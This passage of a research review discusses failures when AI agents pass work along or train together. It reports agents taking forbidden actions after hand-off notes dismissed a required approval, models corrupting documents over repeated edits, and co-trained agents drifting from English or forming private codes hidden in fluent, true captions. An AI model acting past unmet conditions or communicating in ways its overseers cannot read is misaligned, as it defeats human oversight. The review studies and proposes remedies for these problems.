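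A requirement can also stay in the text but no longer be presented as binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) created office tasks with an unmet condition. In one example, a company needs a security approval before it can send a document to a vendor. A reviewer correctly reports that the approval is missing, but the hand-off note calls the approval "a formality", and the next agent tries to send the document.

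No agent took a forbidden action when the note stated the condition in full. When notes left the condition for someone else to deal with, 76.7% of them weakened it and 60.8% of runs ended in a forbidden action. Repeated compression weakened the condition in 97.2% of notes, but only 31.9% of runs ended in a forbidden action.

Sun and colleagues designed these hand-offs to make the condition hard to preserve, and they told the final agent not to stop for mere caveats. The rates therefore don't show how common the problem is in ordinary work. The reviewer, the note's writer and the final agent were separate model calls, but in the repeated-compression test one model simulated the whole series of hand-offs in a single response.

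A bad hand-off can go unnoticed when the final action is correct. In a further test with 64 damaged notes, agents took the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. A prompt to check for authorization reduced this to 1.6%, although the notes were no better. Another agent that relied on the same notes without that prompt could still take the forbidden action.

### Notes written from other notes

Some information disappears because no agent knows that it matters. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one life each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The games' designer had stated each game's rules within the same limit, so a note had enough room for them.

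All six models learned less in the chain. After eight agents, the chain had reached the level that a single agent reached after about two and a half to four lives. To find the cause, Liu changed what the agents could read. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores over the last four lives on the ten games where its chain lost most.

| Setup | Score (0–5) |
|---|---|
| Each note draws on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
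| Each note draws on the full record of all lives so far | 3.47 |
| Each agent reads the full record instead of a note | 4.29 |
| One agent plays every life and remembers them all | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as an agent that had played every life. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.82. These losses are probably exaggerated because they come from the ten worst games. Across all 56 games, the chain scored 3.77 with ordinary notes and 4.16 with notes written from the full record, while the single agent scored 4.41.

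These notes failed in a different way from the lorry story. A rule stated correctly in one note was also correct in the next 89% of the time, but a missing rule was added only 14% of the time. Working out many of the rules took observations from several lives, and each agent had seen only one life and could not compare its observations with those of other agents.

Asking for a list of confirmed and open points, or for a revision of the inherited note, made little difference. A running summary of a long conversation has the same weakness if the program writes each summary from the previous one.

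### Documents damaged by repeated editing

A model working alone can also do this kind of damage. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents to edit from 52 fields, such as accounts, recipes and music notation. They paired each edit with a second one that should undo it. For example, a model might split a ledger into files by expense type, then merge them back in date order. Each edit took place in a new session, so the model saw the current documents but had no memory of earlier edits.

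A perfect model would have returned the original document after ten such pairs. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Python code was the exception, as 17 models preserved it almost perfectly. Newer models may do better, since GPT-5.4 kept 71.5% of the content, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 16 months earlier, kept only 14.7%.

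Laban and colleagues gave four models tools to read files, write files and run code. The models lost about 6 percentage points more with the tools than without them.

Although the average scores decline smoothly, most pairs of edits did little harm to individual documents, and about 80% of the total damage came from occasional failures that lowered a document's score by at least 10 points at once. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38% of runs had at least one such failure, about what one would expect if every pair of edits had a 5% chance of causing one. A user who checks the first edit will therefore usually find nothing wrong. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% of the content after one pair of edits, but after ten pairs GPT-5 had preserved 48% and Kimi K2.5 had preserved 64%.

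## Two translation models trained together stop writing English

In the cases described so far, the models' weights stayed fixed. When developers train two agents together on a shared reward, the agents' language can change along with their weights. The best-known example comes from Facebook's AI research group.

### The negotiating agents at Facebook

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built agents that bargain over a few books, hats and balls. Each agent has its own private point values for the items, which add up to 10, and both agents score zero if they fail to agree. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so they trained it further, using the points it scored as the reward.

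When the researchers updated the weights of both agents, the messages moved away from human language, so they updated only one agent and kept its partner fixed. After every four reward updates, they also gave the learning agent one update on the human dialogues.

Mike Lewis's team at Facebook wanted agents that could talk to people, so it stopped the runs in which they drifted from English and changed the training. Facebook described the problem and the fix in a blog post about the research. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) gave a more dramatic account. It printed an exchange in which one agent repeats "balls have zero to me to me to me to me", and described a language that only the two programs understood. Lewis told Snopes, a fact-checking site, that there was no panic and that the project had not been shut down. The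 Independent later amended its article to make clear that fear had played no part.

The newspaper also suggested that the odd messages were an efficient shorthand. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, had explained that in such a code, saying "the" five times might mean wanting five copies of an item. But the paper gives no scores for the agents that diverged, and it doesn't test whether their repetitions stood for quantities.

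The agents that Lewis and colleagues did evaluate spoke English well enough that few people seemed to notice they were talking to a machine. But reward training had still fitted the learning agent to its partner, a fixed model. The agent averaged 7.1 points against that model, which averaged 4.2. Against people it averaged 4.3, below the 4.7 of the model that had only imitated people, partly because more people walked away without a deal.

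### A game that rewards only the German

Drift is hard to measure in a negotiation because there is no single correct thing to say. Lee and colleagues designed a game that has a correct message. A *speaker* translates a French sentence into English, and a *listener*, which never sees the French, translates that English into German. The sentences are captions from a set of 30,000 images, and each caption exists in all three languages. The researchers could therefore score each English message against a human translation, which they did not use for training.

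Both agents started out as working translators. Lee and colleagues had trained the speaker on French–English pairs and the listener on English–German pairs, all taken from TED talks. They then trained the two together on the captions. The listener learned in the ordinary supervised way, from the correct German. The speaker learned by reinforcement, with the reward

$$R = \log p_{\text{listener}}(\text{German} \mid \text{English message})$$

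If the listener gives the correct German translation a probability of 0.01 after one message and 0.001 after another, the rewards are −4.6 and −6.9, and training makes the first message more likely.

These agents were tiny by present standards. Like all the models in this section, they were simple neural networks that predate large language models. Most of these models were *recurrent* networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary of what they have read. In this game the summary was 256 numbers long. The experiments help show how the drift arises, but the size of the effect in them is little evidence of its size in current models, which have been studied separately.

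### How BLEU scores a translation

The scores in this game use BLEU, the measure of shared word runs that also appeared in the debate study. It covers runs of one to four words. If $p_n$ is the share of the machine's runs of $n$ words that also occur in the reference, $c$ is the length of the machine's text and $r$ is the length of the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \min\left(1,\ e^{1-r/c}\right) \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

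The middle factor lowers the score of a text that is too short.

One reference caption in the game is "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table". Suppose the speaker writes "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table". Ten of the 11 words in the speaker's sentence also occur in the reference, as do 7 of its 10 pairs of consecutive words, 4 of its 9 triples and 1 of its 8 four-word sequences. The score is about 40, although the two sentences mean nearly the same thing.

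After training on the reward alone, the speaker wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". A word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference, so the six copies of "table" count once. The message shares no run of four words with the reference, so the product is zero. This happens so often with single sentences that researchers normally add up the counts over a whole test set before applying the formula.

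Brandizzi lists BLEU among the measures that most research of this kind has relied on. Writing "kid" for "child" lowers a BLEU score as much as writing "punk" for "child", so a fall in BLEU has to be read alongside examples or a second measure.

### What happened to the English

After the joint training, the score for the speaker's English fell from 27.18 to 12.38, while the score for the German at the end of the chain rose from 16.30 to 24.51.

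Some of the improvement in German did not depend on drift. When Lee and colleagues froze the speaker and trained only the listener, the German score rose to 22.37. About three quarters of the gain was therefore possible without changing the English, because the listener adapted to captions and to the speaker's mistakes. Training the speaker as well added about two more points, while the speaker's English score fell by more than half.

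As in the simpler games described earlier, the reward does not measure whether the speaker writes English, and the listener learns to understand whatever the speaker sends. In one run, the speaker used "punk" in its translations of 15 of the 35 test captions whose human translation contains "child". No training text used the word that way. For a caption about a child on a rock, the speaker sent "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the listener produced perfect German.

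A shift like this can build up in small steps. For example, the listener might at first give the German word *Kind* a probability of 0.5 after "child" and 0.02 after "punk", so the speaker gets a higher reward for "child". But the speaker chooses its words partly at random during training, and the listener learns from whatever it receives. If "punk" appears often enough with German captions about children, the listener's probability for *Kind* after "punk" may rise to 0.6, and "punk" then brings the higher reward. Lee and colleagues also gave the speaker a small bonus for varied word choice, to encourage exploration, which would make such shifts more common.

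The speaker drops English grammar for a similar reason. The listener can often produce good German without an English "to" or a full stop, so the speaker loses little by leaving them out. On a separate set of sentences from talks, the drifted speaker produced only 22% of the "to"s in the human translation, compared with 62% for the best of the constrained speakers described below. For nouns the figures were much closer, at 38% and 43%.

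Training also did not penalize the speaker for repetition or reward it for ending a sentence. Its messages grew so long that Lee and colleagues capped them at the length of the French original. They did this partly to keep the measurement fair, because padding lowers a BLEU score even when the rest of the message is good.

The resulting code was not especially efficient. For a toddler eating a snack at a table, the speaker sent "a punk sits sitting sitting next next a airline", and the German translation described a child reading a book. Speakers that stayed closer to English also had better German translations, so drifting from English did not give the agents the best possible score.

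### Rewarding fluent English

One obvious remedy is to put English into the reward. Lee and colleagues used a separate language model, trained on ordinary English, to judge how probable each message was:

$$R = \log p_{\text{listener}}(\text{German} \mid \text{message}) + \beta_{\text{LM}} \log p_{\text{LM}}(\text{message})$$

The number $\beta_{\text{LM}}$ sets how much fluency counts. They also tried a term for meaning, which they called *grounding*. Every caption belongs to a picture, and a model trained to match pictures with captions can estimate how well a message picks out the right one:

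$$R = \log p_{\text{listener}}(\text{German} \mid \text{message}) + \beta_{\text{G}} \log p_{\text{G}}(\text{picture} \mid \text{message})$$

The table shows the average BLEU scores over three runs. "Wikipedia" and "captions" refer to the text on which the language model had trained.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the game) | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Listener only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
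| Task reward | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task + picture | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task + fluency (Wikipedia) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task + fluency (captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Task + fluency (Wikipedia) + picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Task + fluency (captions) + picture | 26.24 | 27.86 |

A model that translated directly from French to German, with no English in between, scored 30.73.

The fluency term recovers most of the lost English, but it can't ensure that the meaning is preserved, because it doesn't take the French sentence into account. It even gives the speaker an incentive to leave things out, because the log probability of a sentence is a sum over its words and each word adds a negative amount. If "black" has a probability of 0.05 in its position, including it lowers the score by about 3 points before weighting, since log 0.05 is about -3.

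With the fluency reward, for example, the speaker left out the colour of the old man's jacket, writing "a old man in a jacket looking on the table" followed by stray quotation marks. The colour was missing from the German too. Across the test sentences from talks, the speaker's recall of adjectives fell from 32% with the task reward alone to 21% with the fluency term, then rose back to 33% when the picture was added. The quotation marks probably come from the language model, since they are common in its training text and rare in captions.

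A fluency score can improve while the meaning gets worse. Messages from models trained for fluency alone were slightly more probable as English than messages from models trained for both fluency and grounding, but they were further from the human translations.

The pictures' contribution is less certain. They raised the English score by 1.1 to 2.0 points with every language model tested, but for some models the score varied by more than a point from run to run. Lee and colleagues report a significant difference in every case, using a test that compared sentences from one typical run of each method. The test shows that those two runs differ, but not how often a new pair would give the same result. Training with pictures but without the fluency term left the English almost as broken as before. Grounding of this kind also requires something visible for the words to refer to, which most office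 tasks don't have.

### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues looked for a remedy that needs neither pictures nor a separate judge of English. They called it *seeded iterated learning*. It adapts the iterated learning that Griffiths and Kalish analysed. In the translation game, it works as follows:

1. Start with a speaker and a listener that have learned from human translations. These are the students.
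2. Copy both. The copies are the teachers.
3. Train the teachers on the task for 4,000 steps. Their German improves and their English begins to drift.
4. Have the teacher speaker translate French captions into English, always choosing the most probable next word.
5. Train the student speaker on these translations for just 200 steps.
6. Train the student listener for 300 steps to turn the student speaker's English into German, with the speaker frozen.
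7. Discard the teachers, copy the students again and repeat.

Human translations enter only at the start. After that, the student speaker learns from its teacher's sentences and never from the reward.

Griffiths and Kalish's theorem implies that a chain of learners forgets its first language, a problem Lu and colleagues discuss in an appendix. The theorem describes new learners that all begin with the same expectations, whereas each student here begins with the previous student's weights. Lu and colleagues cite a later result by Chazelle and Wang, in which a chain probably stays near its starting language if each learner stays close to its teacher and sees enough examples. This result also assumes ideal statistical learners. Lu and colleagues also tried resetting every student to the original human-trained model, but the German soon stopped improving.

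They also trained the speaker differently from Lee and colleagues. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the speaker gets one score for a whole sentence and has to find out by trial which words earned it. The *Gumbel straight-through* method passes the listener's error back to each word. For every possible next word $w$, the program adds random noise $g_w$ to the word's log probability and computes

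$$y_w = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\log p(w) + g_w}{\tau}\right)$$

Softmax turns the results into shares that add up to 1, and $\tau$ controls how even they are. The speaker sends the word with the largest share, but the program calculates the correction as if the speaker had sent a blend of all the words in those proportions. A blend can be adjusted smoothly, so the program can work out which words to make more or less likely.

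### German gained without losing English

With the usual joint training, the German score rose by 11.3 points and the English score fell by 10.2. With seeded iterated learning, the German score rose by 12.6 points and the English score stayed the same. The table, from the paper's appendix, gives each method's scores when its German was best. At that point, the loss of English under the usual joint training is larger, at about 15 points. The last column shows how often a separate model could use the English to pick the right picture out of 20.

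| Training | German | English | Right picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the game) | 15.68 | 29.39 | 21.9 |
| Listener only | 22.02 | 29.39 | 21.9 |
| Task only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 9.7 |
| Task only, length capped | 26.94 | 23.41 | 18.9 |
| Task + human data, weight 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 13.6 |
| Task + human data, weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 23.7 |
| Task + human data, weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 23.5 |
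| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 21.7 |

The length cap recovers about nine BLEU points, though some of that gain probably comes from cutting padding. One uncapped message reads "a nice baby smiles of another child" followed by a row of full stops, which lower the BLEU score without changing the meaning. Cutting padding does not explain the whole gain, since the capped messages were also better at identifying pictures.

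Even with the same cap, the English fell by about 15 points in the experiments of Lee and colleagues and by only 6 here. The two sets of models also differed in their starting scores and vocabularies, so this is not a clean comparison of reinforcement learning with the Gumbel method. It does show that the amount of drift depends heavily on details of the training. The fairest comparison between the remedies comes from Lu and colleagues' own version of the fluency reward, which reduced drift in their setup but left more of it than seeded iterated learning did. (A KL penalty did worse than no brake at all, which they blame on the part of it that encourages variety.)

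A stable average can also hide some odd sentences. For a man climbing a rock wall in a harness, the speaker trained with seeded iterated learning wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". It described a man cooking burgers as "doing the datadon a black barbecue". The original speaker also had trouble with rare words, but its description of the climber, "a man named after a rock man", used only English words.

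Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to choose between pairs of translations. When participants could see the French, they preferred the speaker trained with seeded iterated learning to the ordinarily trained one 88% of the time. They preferred it to the original speaker 60% of the time, but with so few comparisons, that could easily be chance. They liked the human caption best.

### Whether a bottleneck filters out the drift

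Lu and colleagues explain their results with a *learning bottleneck*, an idea from the linguist Simon Kirby. A learner with little exposure to a language will pick up its regular patterns before its exceptions. Suppose a teacher has begun to write "punk" in a few captions about children but still follows English word order in most of its sentences. In 200 steps, a student can learn a good deal about word order, because nearly every example shows it, but will see few examples of "punk". Recent, irregular drift should therefore disappear at each hand-over, while the gains on the task survive.

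The main evidence is that, after most rounds of imitation, a separate language model assigned higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's.

A simpler possible explanation is that the student's English is better because the student lags behind the teacher, with no filter needed. The student starts from weights that have not yet been through the latest round of reward training, and 200 steps may move it only part of the way towards the teacher. A lag can't explain everything, though, because by the end the student's English was more probable than the original speaker's, with an average score of 2.15 against 2.49, where lower means more probable. Some of that may come from the student getting used to captions, since the language model that scored the English was trained on captions. One way to separate the two explanations would be to blend the student's and teacher's weights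 directly, without imitation, and check whether the English is as good at the same German score.

A second test used a toy game in which the speaker describes objects with five properties, each with five possible values. If limited exposure protects the language, a student that imitates the teacher for longer should pick up more of the drift. This didn't happen when the student copied only the teacher's single best message for each object. When it copied the teacher's full set of probabilities, longer imitation did make the language worse. Lu and colleagues take this as support for the bottleneck. The difference between the two results also suggests that much of the filtering comes from copying only the best message, which hides the teacher's less likely choices, and that the small number of imitation steps may matter less.

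The toy game also shows that drift depends on how well the agents know the language beforehand. The human-taught stage covered just 10 of the 3,125 possible objects. When the researchers added more objects to that stage, the agents solved the whole game in the intended language without drifting.

Seeded iterated learning keeps the agents writing English only while it continues. Lu and colleagues stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps in the translation game and went on with ordinary joint training. Each time, the English immediately began to collapse, while the German kept improving. The procedure had been continually correcting the agents without bringing them to a state where English was the best way to earn the reward.

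### Mixing in human data

The older remedy is to keep showing the agents human language while they train on the task, as Lewis and colleagues did between their reward updates. In the simplest version, the program minimises a weighted sum:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{human}}$$

The choice of $\alpha$ trades German quality against English quality. In the table above, a weight of 0.1 gives good German and poor English, while a weight of 5 gives the best English but scores 3.6 points lower in German than seeded iterated learning. A weight of 1 scores only 0.9 points lower than seeded iterated learning in German and slightly higher in English, and its messages identify the right picture a little more often. On these numbers, a developer with good human data and time to tune the weight would have had little reason to switch methods.

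Lowe and colleagues studied when to introduce human examples. They call any combination of human examples and joint training *supervised self-play*, and they judged it by how accurately a listener interpreted the intended language on new cases. Their clearest result is that the human examples should come first. Letting agents invent a language and then translating it into a human one took more examples than starting with them, though some researchers had hoped a few would be enough.

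For example, suppose there are four colours and four words, and human examples cover only red and blue. If the agents learn these first, joint training assigns the two remaining words to green and yellow without disturbing the others. Now suppose the agents begin by inventing their own code, in which "red" means green. The human examples later teach them that "red" means red, but nothing leads them to find a new word for green. "Red" now has two meanings, and the agents can no longer solve the task. Lowe and colleagues saw this kind of confusion in a game with ten values. Even when they gave the agents invented languages with exactly the right structure and only the words shuffled, the agents still needed about three times as many human examples.

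Having the human examples first was not enough in a harder game, where agents described photographs in English. A single block of joint training after the human examples did much worse than switching back and forth between the two. During the switching, performance in English usually dropped after each block of joint training, then recovered after the next block of human examples and rose past its earlier level. Freezing the speaker some of the time helped slightly, though the differences among the alternating schedules were small. (Lowe and colleagues credit this idea to Lewis and colleagues, who in fact froze the learning agent's whole partner.)

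The biggest improvement came from using many pairs of agents. Lowe and colleagues trained 50 pairs from different random starting points, then trained one new agent to imitate them all. It understood English better than an agent from a single pair. Taking a majority vote among all 50 worked better still, but required 50 times the computation. Each pair presumably drifts from English in a different way, so the habits they share are more likely to be English.

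### A late collapse and a combined method

Mixing in human data has a weakness that appears only in long runs. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) returned to the translation game and found that the English held up for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly collapsed. A developer who had stopped the test at 100,000 steps would have concluded that the method was safe. The collapse was reproducible, and giving the human data more weight only postponed it and lowered the German score.

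Seeded iterated learning had no such collapse, and its speaker wrote fluent sentences. But that speaker gave human translations of the captions a lower probability than the speaker trained with human data did, so it had become a poorer model of how people write.

The combined method puts the human data into the teacher's training. The teacher minimises $L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{human}}$, and the student learns only from the teacher's translations, as before. Over five runs, this gave about the same German score as the other two methods and the highest English score, with no late collapse. It also brought the speaker closer to human writing than seeded iterated learning alone did, though not as close as mixing in human data throughout. Adding human sentences to the student's training data instead gave unstable results that depended heavily on the proportions.

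To find out why the late collapse happens, Lu and colleagues compared the directions in which the two parts of the loss pushed the speaker's weights. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Early in training, the cosine stayed near zero. It began to turn negative at about the point where the English collapsed, and this did not happen with the combined method. They suspect that the two goals conflict because TED talks and picture captions use different words at different rates.

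The timing fits that account, but it would also fit the reverse, in which the English collapses for some other reason and examples of good English then conflict with what the task rewards. Training on human data from the same domain as the task would help to decide between the two explanations. If the mismatch is to blame, agents that train on human captions while they translate captions should not collapse.

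## Fluent messages with private meanings

Anyone who reads "table table table" can see that the translation agents have stopped writing English. Drift is much harder to notice when every message is a fluent and accurate English description. Lazaridou and colleagues found that two agents trained together can still give such a message a private meaning that a human reader would miss.

### A game with two pictures

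Their game uses 10,000 clip-art scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny, with about six human-written captions per scene. The speaker and listener see the same two pictures. The speaker, who knows which one is the target, sends a message, and the listener picks a picture. The researchers prepared 1,000 easy pairs and 1,000 difficult ones, in which the pictures are more alike. The results below are for the difficult pairs.

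Ordinary captions work well in this game. When one person sent another a random caption of the target, the second person picked correctly 81% of the time. When the sender could see both pictures and choose the most helpful caption, success rose to 97%.

The researchers trained each speaker with a listener that learned alongside it, then collected 400 human guesses per speaker. They mixed messages from different speakers so people could not get used to one speaker's habits. Random guessing would score 0.50. The fixed listener in the third column is a separate model, described below.

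| Speaker | Own partner | Fixed listener | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.98 | – | 0.50 |
| Captioner, no reward training | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Reward fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Reward + human captions, weight 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Reward + human captions, weight 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
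| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The speaker trained from scratch had 100 symbols with no prior meaning, so people could only guess. The other speakers build on a *captioner*, a model trained on human captions to describe the target without seeing the other picture. Fine-tuning the captioner on the game's reward made it slightly better with its partner but much worse with people. The KL penalty recovered less than half of the loss with people. All four speakers whose captioner changed during reward training did worse with people than the captioner that had never played the game.

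These were small recurrent networks, like the translators, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current models.

### Measuring three kinds of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues applied their tests for structural, semantic and pragmatic drift to find out what had gone wrong. The structural score is the message's log probability, $\log p(m)$, and the semantic score is its log probability given the target picture $i$, $\log p(m \mid i)$. Lower scores mean more drift. They also counted how many of a message's words, excluding common ones like "the", appear in human captions of the same picture. The last column is their measure of pragmatic drift.

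| Speaker | Structural | Semantic | Shared words | Partner minus human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner | −8.63 | −7.72 | 0.73 | −0.01 |
| Reward fine-tuning | −442.00 | −279.55 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| With KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Human captions, weight 0.1 | −18.08 | −19.67 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Human captions, weight 1 | −10.68 | −10.64 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Product-of-experts reranker | −10.18 | −8.79 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
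| Noisy-channel reranker | −10.02 | −8.59 | 0.76 | −0.03 |

Without the KL penalty, the fine-tuned speaker described a camping scene as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. With the penalty, it wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", which is grammatical but false.

The semantic score also partly measures fluency, because a garbled sentence is improbable whatever the picture shows. Subtracting the structural score gives a rough estimate of how much the picture helps predict the sentence. The picture raises the log probability by 1.43 for the noisy-channel reranker's sentences, but by only 0.04 for those of the speaker trained with human captions at weight 1, although the two speakers are almost equally fluent. The second speaker seems to write plausible sentences that have little to do with the target.

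Even this comparison does not predict how well people will understand the messages. The picture helps about as much with the KL-penalized speaker's messages (0.97) as with the captioner's (0.91), yet people did 9 points worse with the KL-penalized speaker's. The count of shared words significantly predicted whether people would understand a message for six of the nine speakers tested, and the semantic score for none. But counting shared words requires human captions of the same picture, which a developer will rarely have.

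### Choosing a sentence instead of writing one

The two rerankers did best with people. They keep the reward away from the part of the speaker that writes:

1. Train a captioner on human captions, then freeze it.
2. Draw 20 sentences from the captioner, which sees only the target.
3. Score each sentence with a small network that sees both pictures.
4. Send one sentence, chosen according to the scores.
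5. Use the listener's answer to adjust the scoring network and nothing else in the speaker.

In the noisy-channel version, the probability of sending sentence $s$ about target $t$ is

$$\pi(s) \propto p(t \mid s, u)\; p(s \mid u_t)$$

where $u$ stands for both pictures and $u_t$ for the target alone. The first factor is the speaker's own estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading $s$. The second is the captioner's probability for the sentence.

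Suppose the speaker has two candidate sentences. The captioner gives "Jenny is wearing a hat" a probability of 0.6, but Jenny wears a hat in both pictures, so a listener would be right half the time, and the product is 0.30. "Jenny is holding a kite" has a probability of only 0.4, but a listener would be right 90% of the time, so the product is 0.36. The speaker therefore favours the kite sentence, even though the captioner gave the hat sentence a higher probability.

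The product-of-experts version scores sentences directly, without estimating how a listener would read them. The version reported in the tables above also ignores the captioner's probabilities. It did better than the noisy-channel version when paired with its partner, but worse when paired with people. For a tent on the ground, one of its messages was "the tent is in the tree". The captioner sometimes proposes false sentences, and a scorer trained only on the reward can learn to use them as signals.

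A reranker can send only what the captioner proposes. Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to do poorly with a general language model, because all 20 sentences the model proposes might be irrelevant. Choosing among samples also works in pipelines where no model is trained.

### True captions with a second meaning

Because the captioner made mistakes, the experiments with it don't show whether private meanings can arise when every message is true. To test this, Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the captioner's sentences with up to five human captions of each target picture, and the product-of-experts reranker could only choose among them. This guaranteed that every message was fluent and accurate, so structural and semantic drift were impossible.

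The experiment had three runs, and in each one the reward could change more of the system. The listener's language network learned in every run. The *image networks*, which turn a picture into numbers that the rest of the agent uses, were frozen at first.

| Parts of the agents that also learned | Own partner | Humans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of caption | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Choice of caption, speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
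| Choice of caption, both image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

As more parts learned together, the partner's success rose by 8 points, while people's fell from 0.92 to 0.88. That fall is small and could just about be chance if each figure rests on 400 guesses, as in the main comparison. But if the partner had improved because the captions were better, people would have improved too.

In one test, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess, but the trained listener picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the agents gave the sentence an extra meaning, such as "Mike's hat is yellow" or "the target is the darker picture".

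Suppose the second guess is right. The speaker chooses the caption about Mike's hat when the target is the darker picture and a caption about Jenny when the target is the brighter one. The listener can learn this pattern because it is told the right answer after every game. Neither agent misuses a word, because the information lies in which true sentence the speaker picks. A choice among five captions can carry up to 2.3 bits ($\log_2 5$), and telling two pictures apart takes only one. Unfreezing the image networks probably widened the gap by letting the agents become sensitive to details, such as brightness, that people would not expect a caption about a hat to convey.

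A gap of zero would not rule out such a code, because the trained listeners understand ordinary captions less well than people do. With random true captions, the listeners scored 0.74 and people scored 0.81. A private convention could make up for that weakness and leave the two scores equal.

People form private conventions too, which psychologists call *conceptual pacts*. Two people who keep describing the same odd shape will soon call it "the dinosaur". Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, looked for such pacts between copies of GPT-5 with fixed weights. Late in a session, human pairs used about 30% as many content words as at the start, while the GPT-5 pairs still used about 90%. The researchers also spliced together rounds from different pairs that had described the same shape. The shared wording mostly disappeared for people, but about 98% of GPT-5's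 turns contained shared wording whether or not the agents had talked to each other, so it came from the model's usual vocabulary.

That experiment gave the agents no reason to be brief, and they encountered each shape only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. Still, the result suggests that the conventions in the picture game came from training the agents together, and that just letting two models talk may not produce them.

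### A listener that does not adapt

The researchers trained the fixed listener on human captions and froze it before the game began. For each picture, they chose the caption that shared the fewest words with captions of the other picture, and trained the listener to pick the right picture from it. For the six speakers in the first table that combine captions with reward, the fixed listener's success differed from human success by an average of 2 points, compared with 15 for the co-trained partner.

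A listener trained alongside the speaker can learn that "Mike has a hat" goes with darker pictures. Freezing the listener prevents this, so its score drops when the speaker moves away from the captions the listener was trained on.

The fixed listener can also supply the reward in training. When it did, human success rose from 0.69 to 0.75 with the KL-penalized speaker and from 0.81 to 0.86 with the product-of-experts reranker. It rose 1 point with the noisy-channel reranker and fell 3 points with the speaker trained with human captions at weight 0.1. But the listener became a worse predictor of human success. With the product-of-experts reranker it scored 0.93, 7 points above people, although the two scores had been equal when that speaker trained with another listener. A speaker can learn a listener's peculiarities even when the listener is not being trained.

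*Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) describes a speaker model that learned messages that worked with one listener model but not with another. The speaker had to describe one of three pictures of coloured shapes to a fixed listener. When it could use 15 words, it scored 99% with that listener and 80% with another that had learned the same language separately. When it could use about 51,000 words and word pieces, it scored 98% with the first listener and about 36% with the second, barely above chance. In that case, only 1% of what it sent came from the language of shapes and colours. The first listener had never seen the other words but still responded to them confidently, and the speaker learned which ones triggered the right answer.

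Training against 30 listeners at once largely closed the gap, because listeners that respond the same way to "red square" tend to respond differently to nonsense. Even then, only about half of what the speaker sent was in the original vocabulary. Developers who train a speaker against a fixed listener should therefore test it with a different one.

Training a speaker with a fixed listener has since worked for a much larger model. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker with 12 billion weights to prefer the shortest message that a listener understood. The listener had learned from human captions and stayed fixed while the speaker trained. When the speaker later described the same four photographs to people several times, its messages became 41% shorter and people's success rose by 16%. People could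 follow these conventions because they saw them develop during the conversation, whereas no human listener had seen the training in which the convention about Mike's hat developed.

Joint training does not always harm a speaker's captions. Dutta and Dukkipati (2025), in *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities*, trained a modern captioning model together with a listener that had to find the right picture among 1,250. The captions' overlap with human ones, measured by BLEU, rose slightly from 27.8 to 29.0. However, overlap can't rule out private meanings, since "Mike has a hat" was itself a human caption.

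Adapting to a partner also has benefits. *Emergent Communication* (2022) studies agents that invent a language from scratch. It separates their training into two parts, one that makes messages informative and one that fits them to the listener. The second part overfits, so performance on it keeps improving for familiar objects while getting worse for new ones. Yet giving it less weight made the agents worse at describing new objects. Other remedies therefore let the agents keep adapting but make a private code less useful.

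### Several tasks at once

One remedy is to make the same words serve several tasks. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) uses a strategy game in which an instructor gives orders such as "attack with dragon" and an executor controls the army. Both agents first imitated people and then trained together on a reward for winning. The instructor can only choose from the 500 most common orders in a set of human games, so its English can't deteriorate, but the executor can learn to respond to an order by doing something else.

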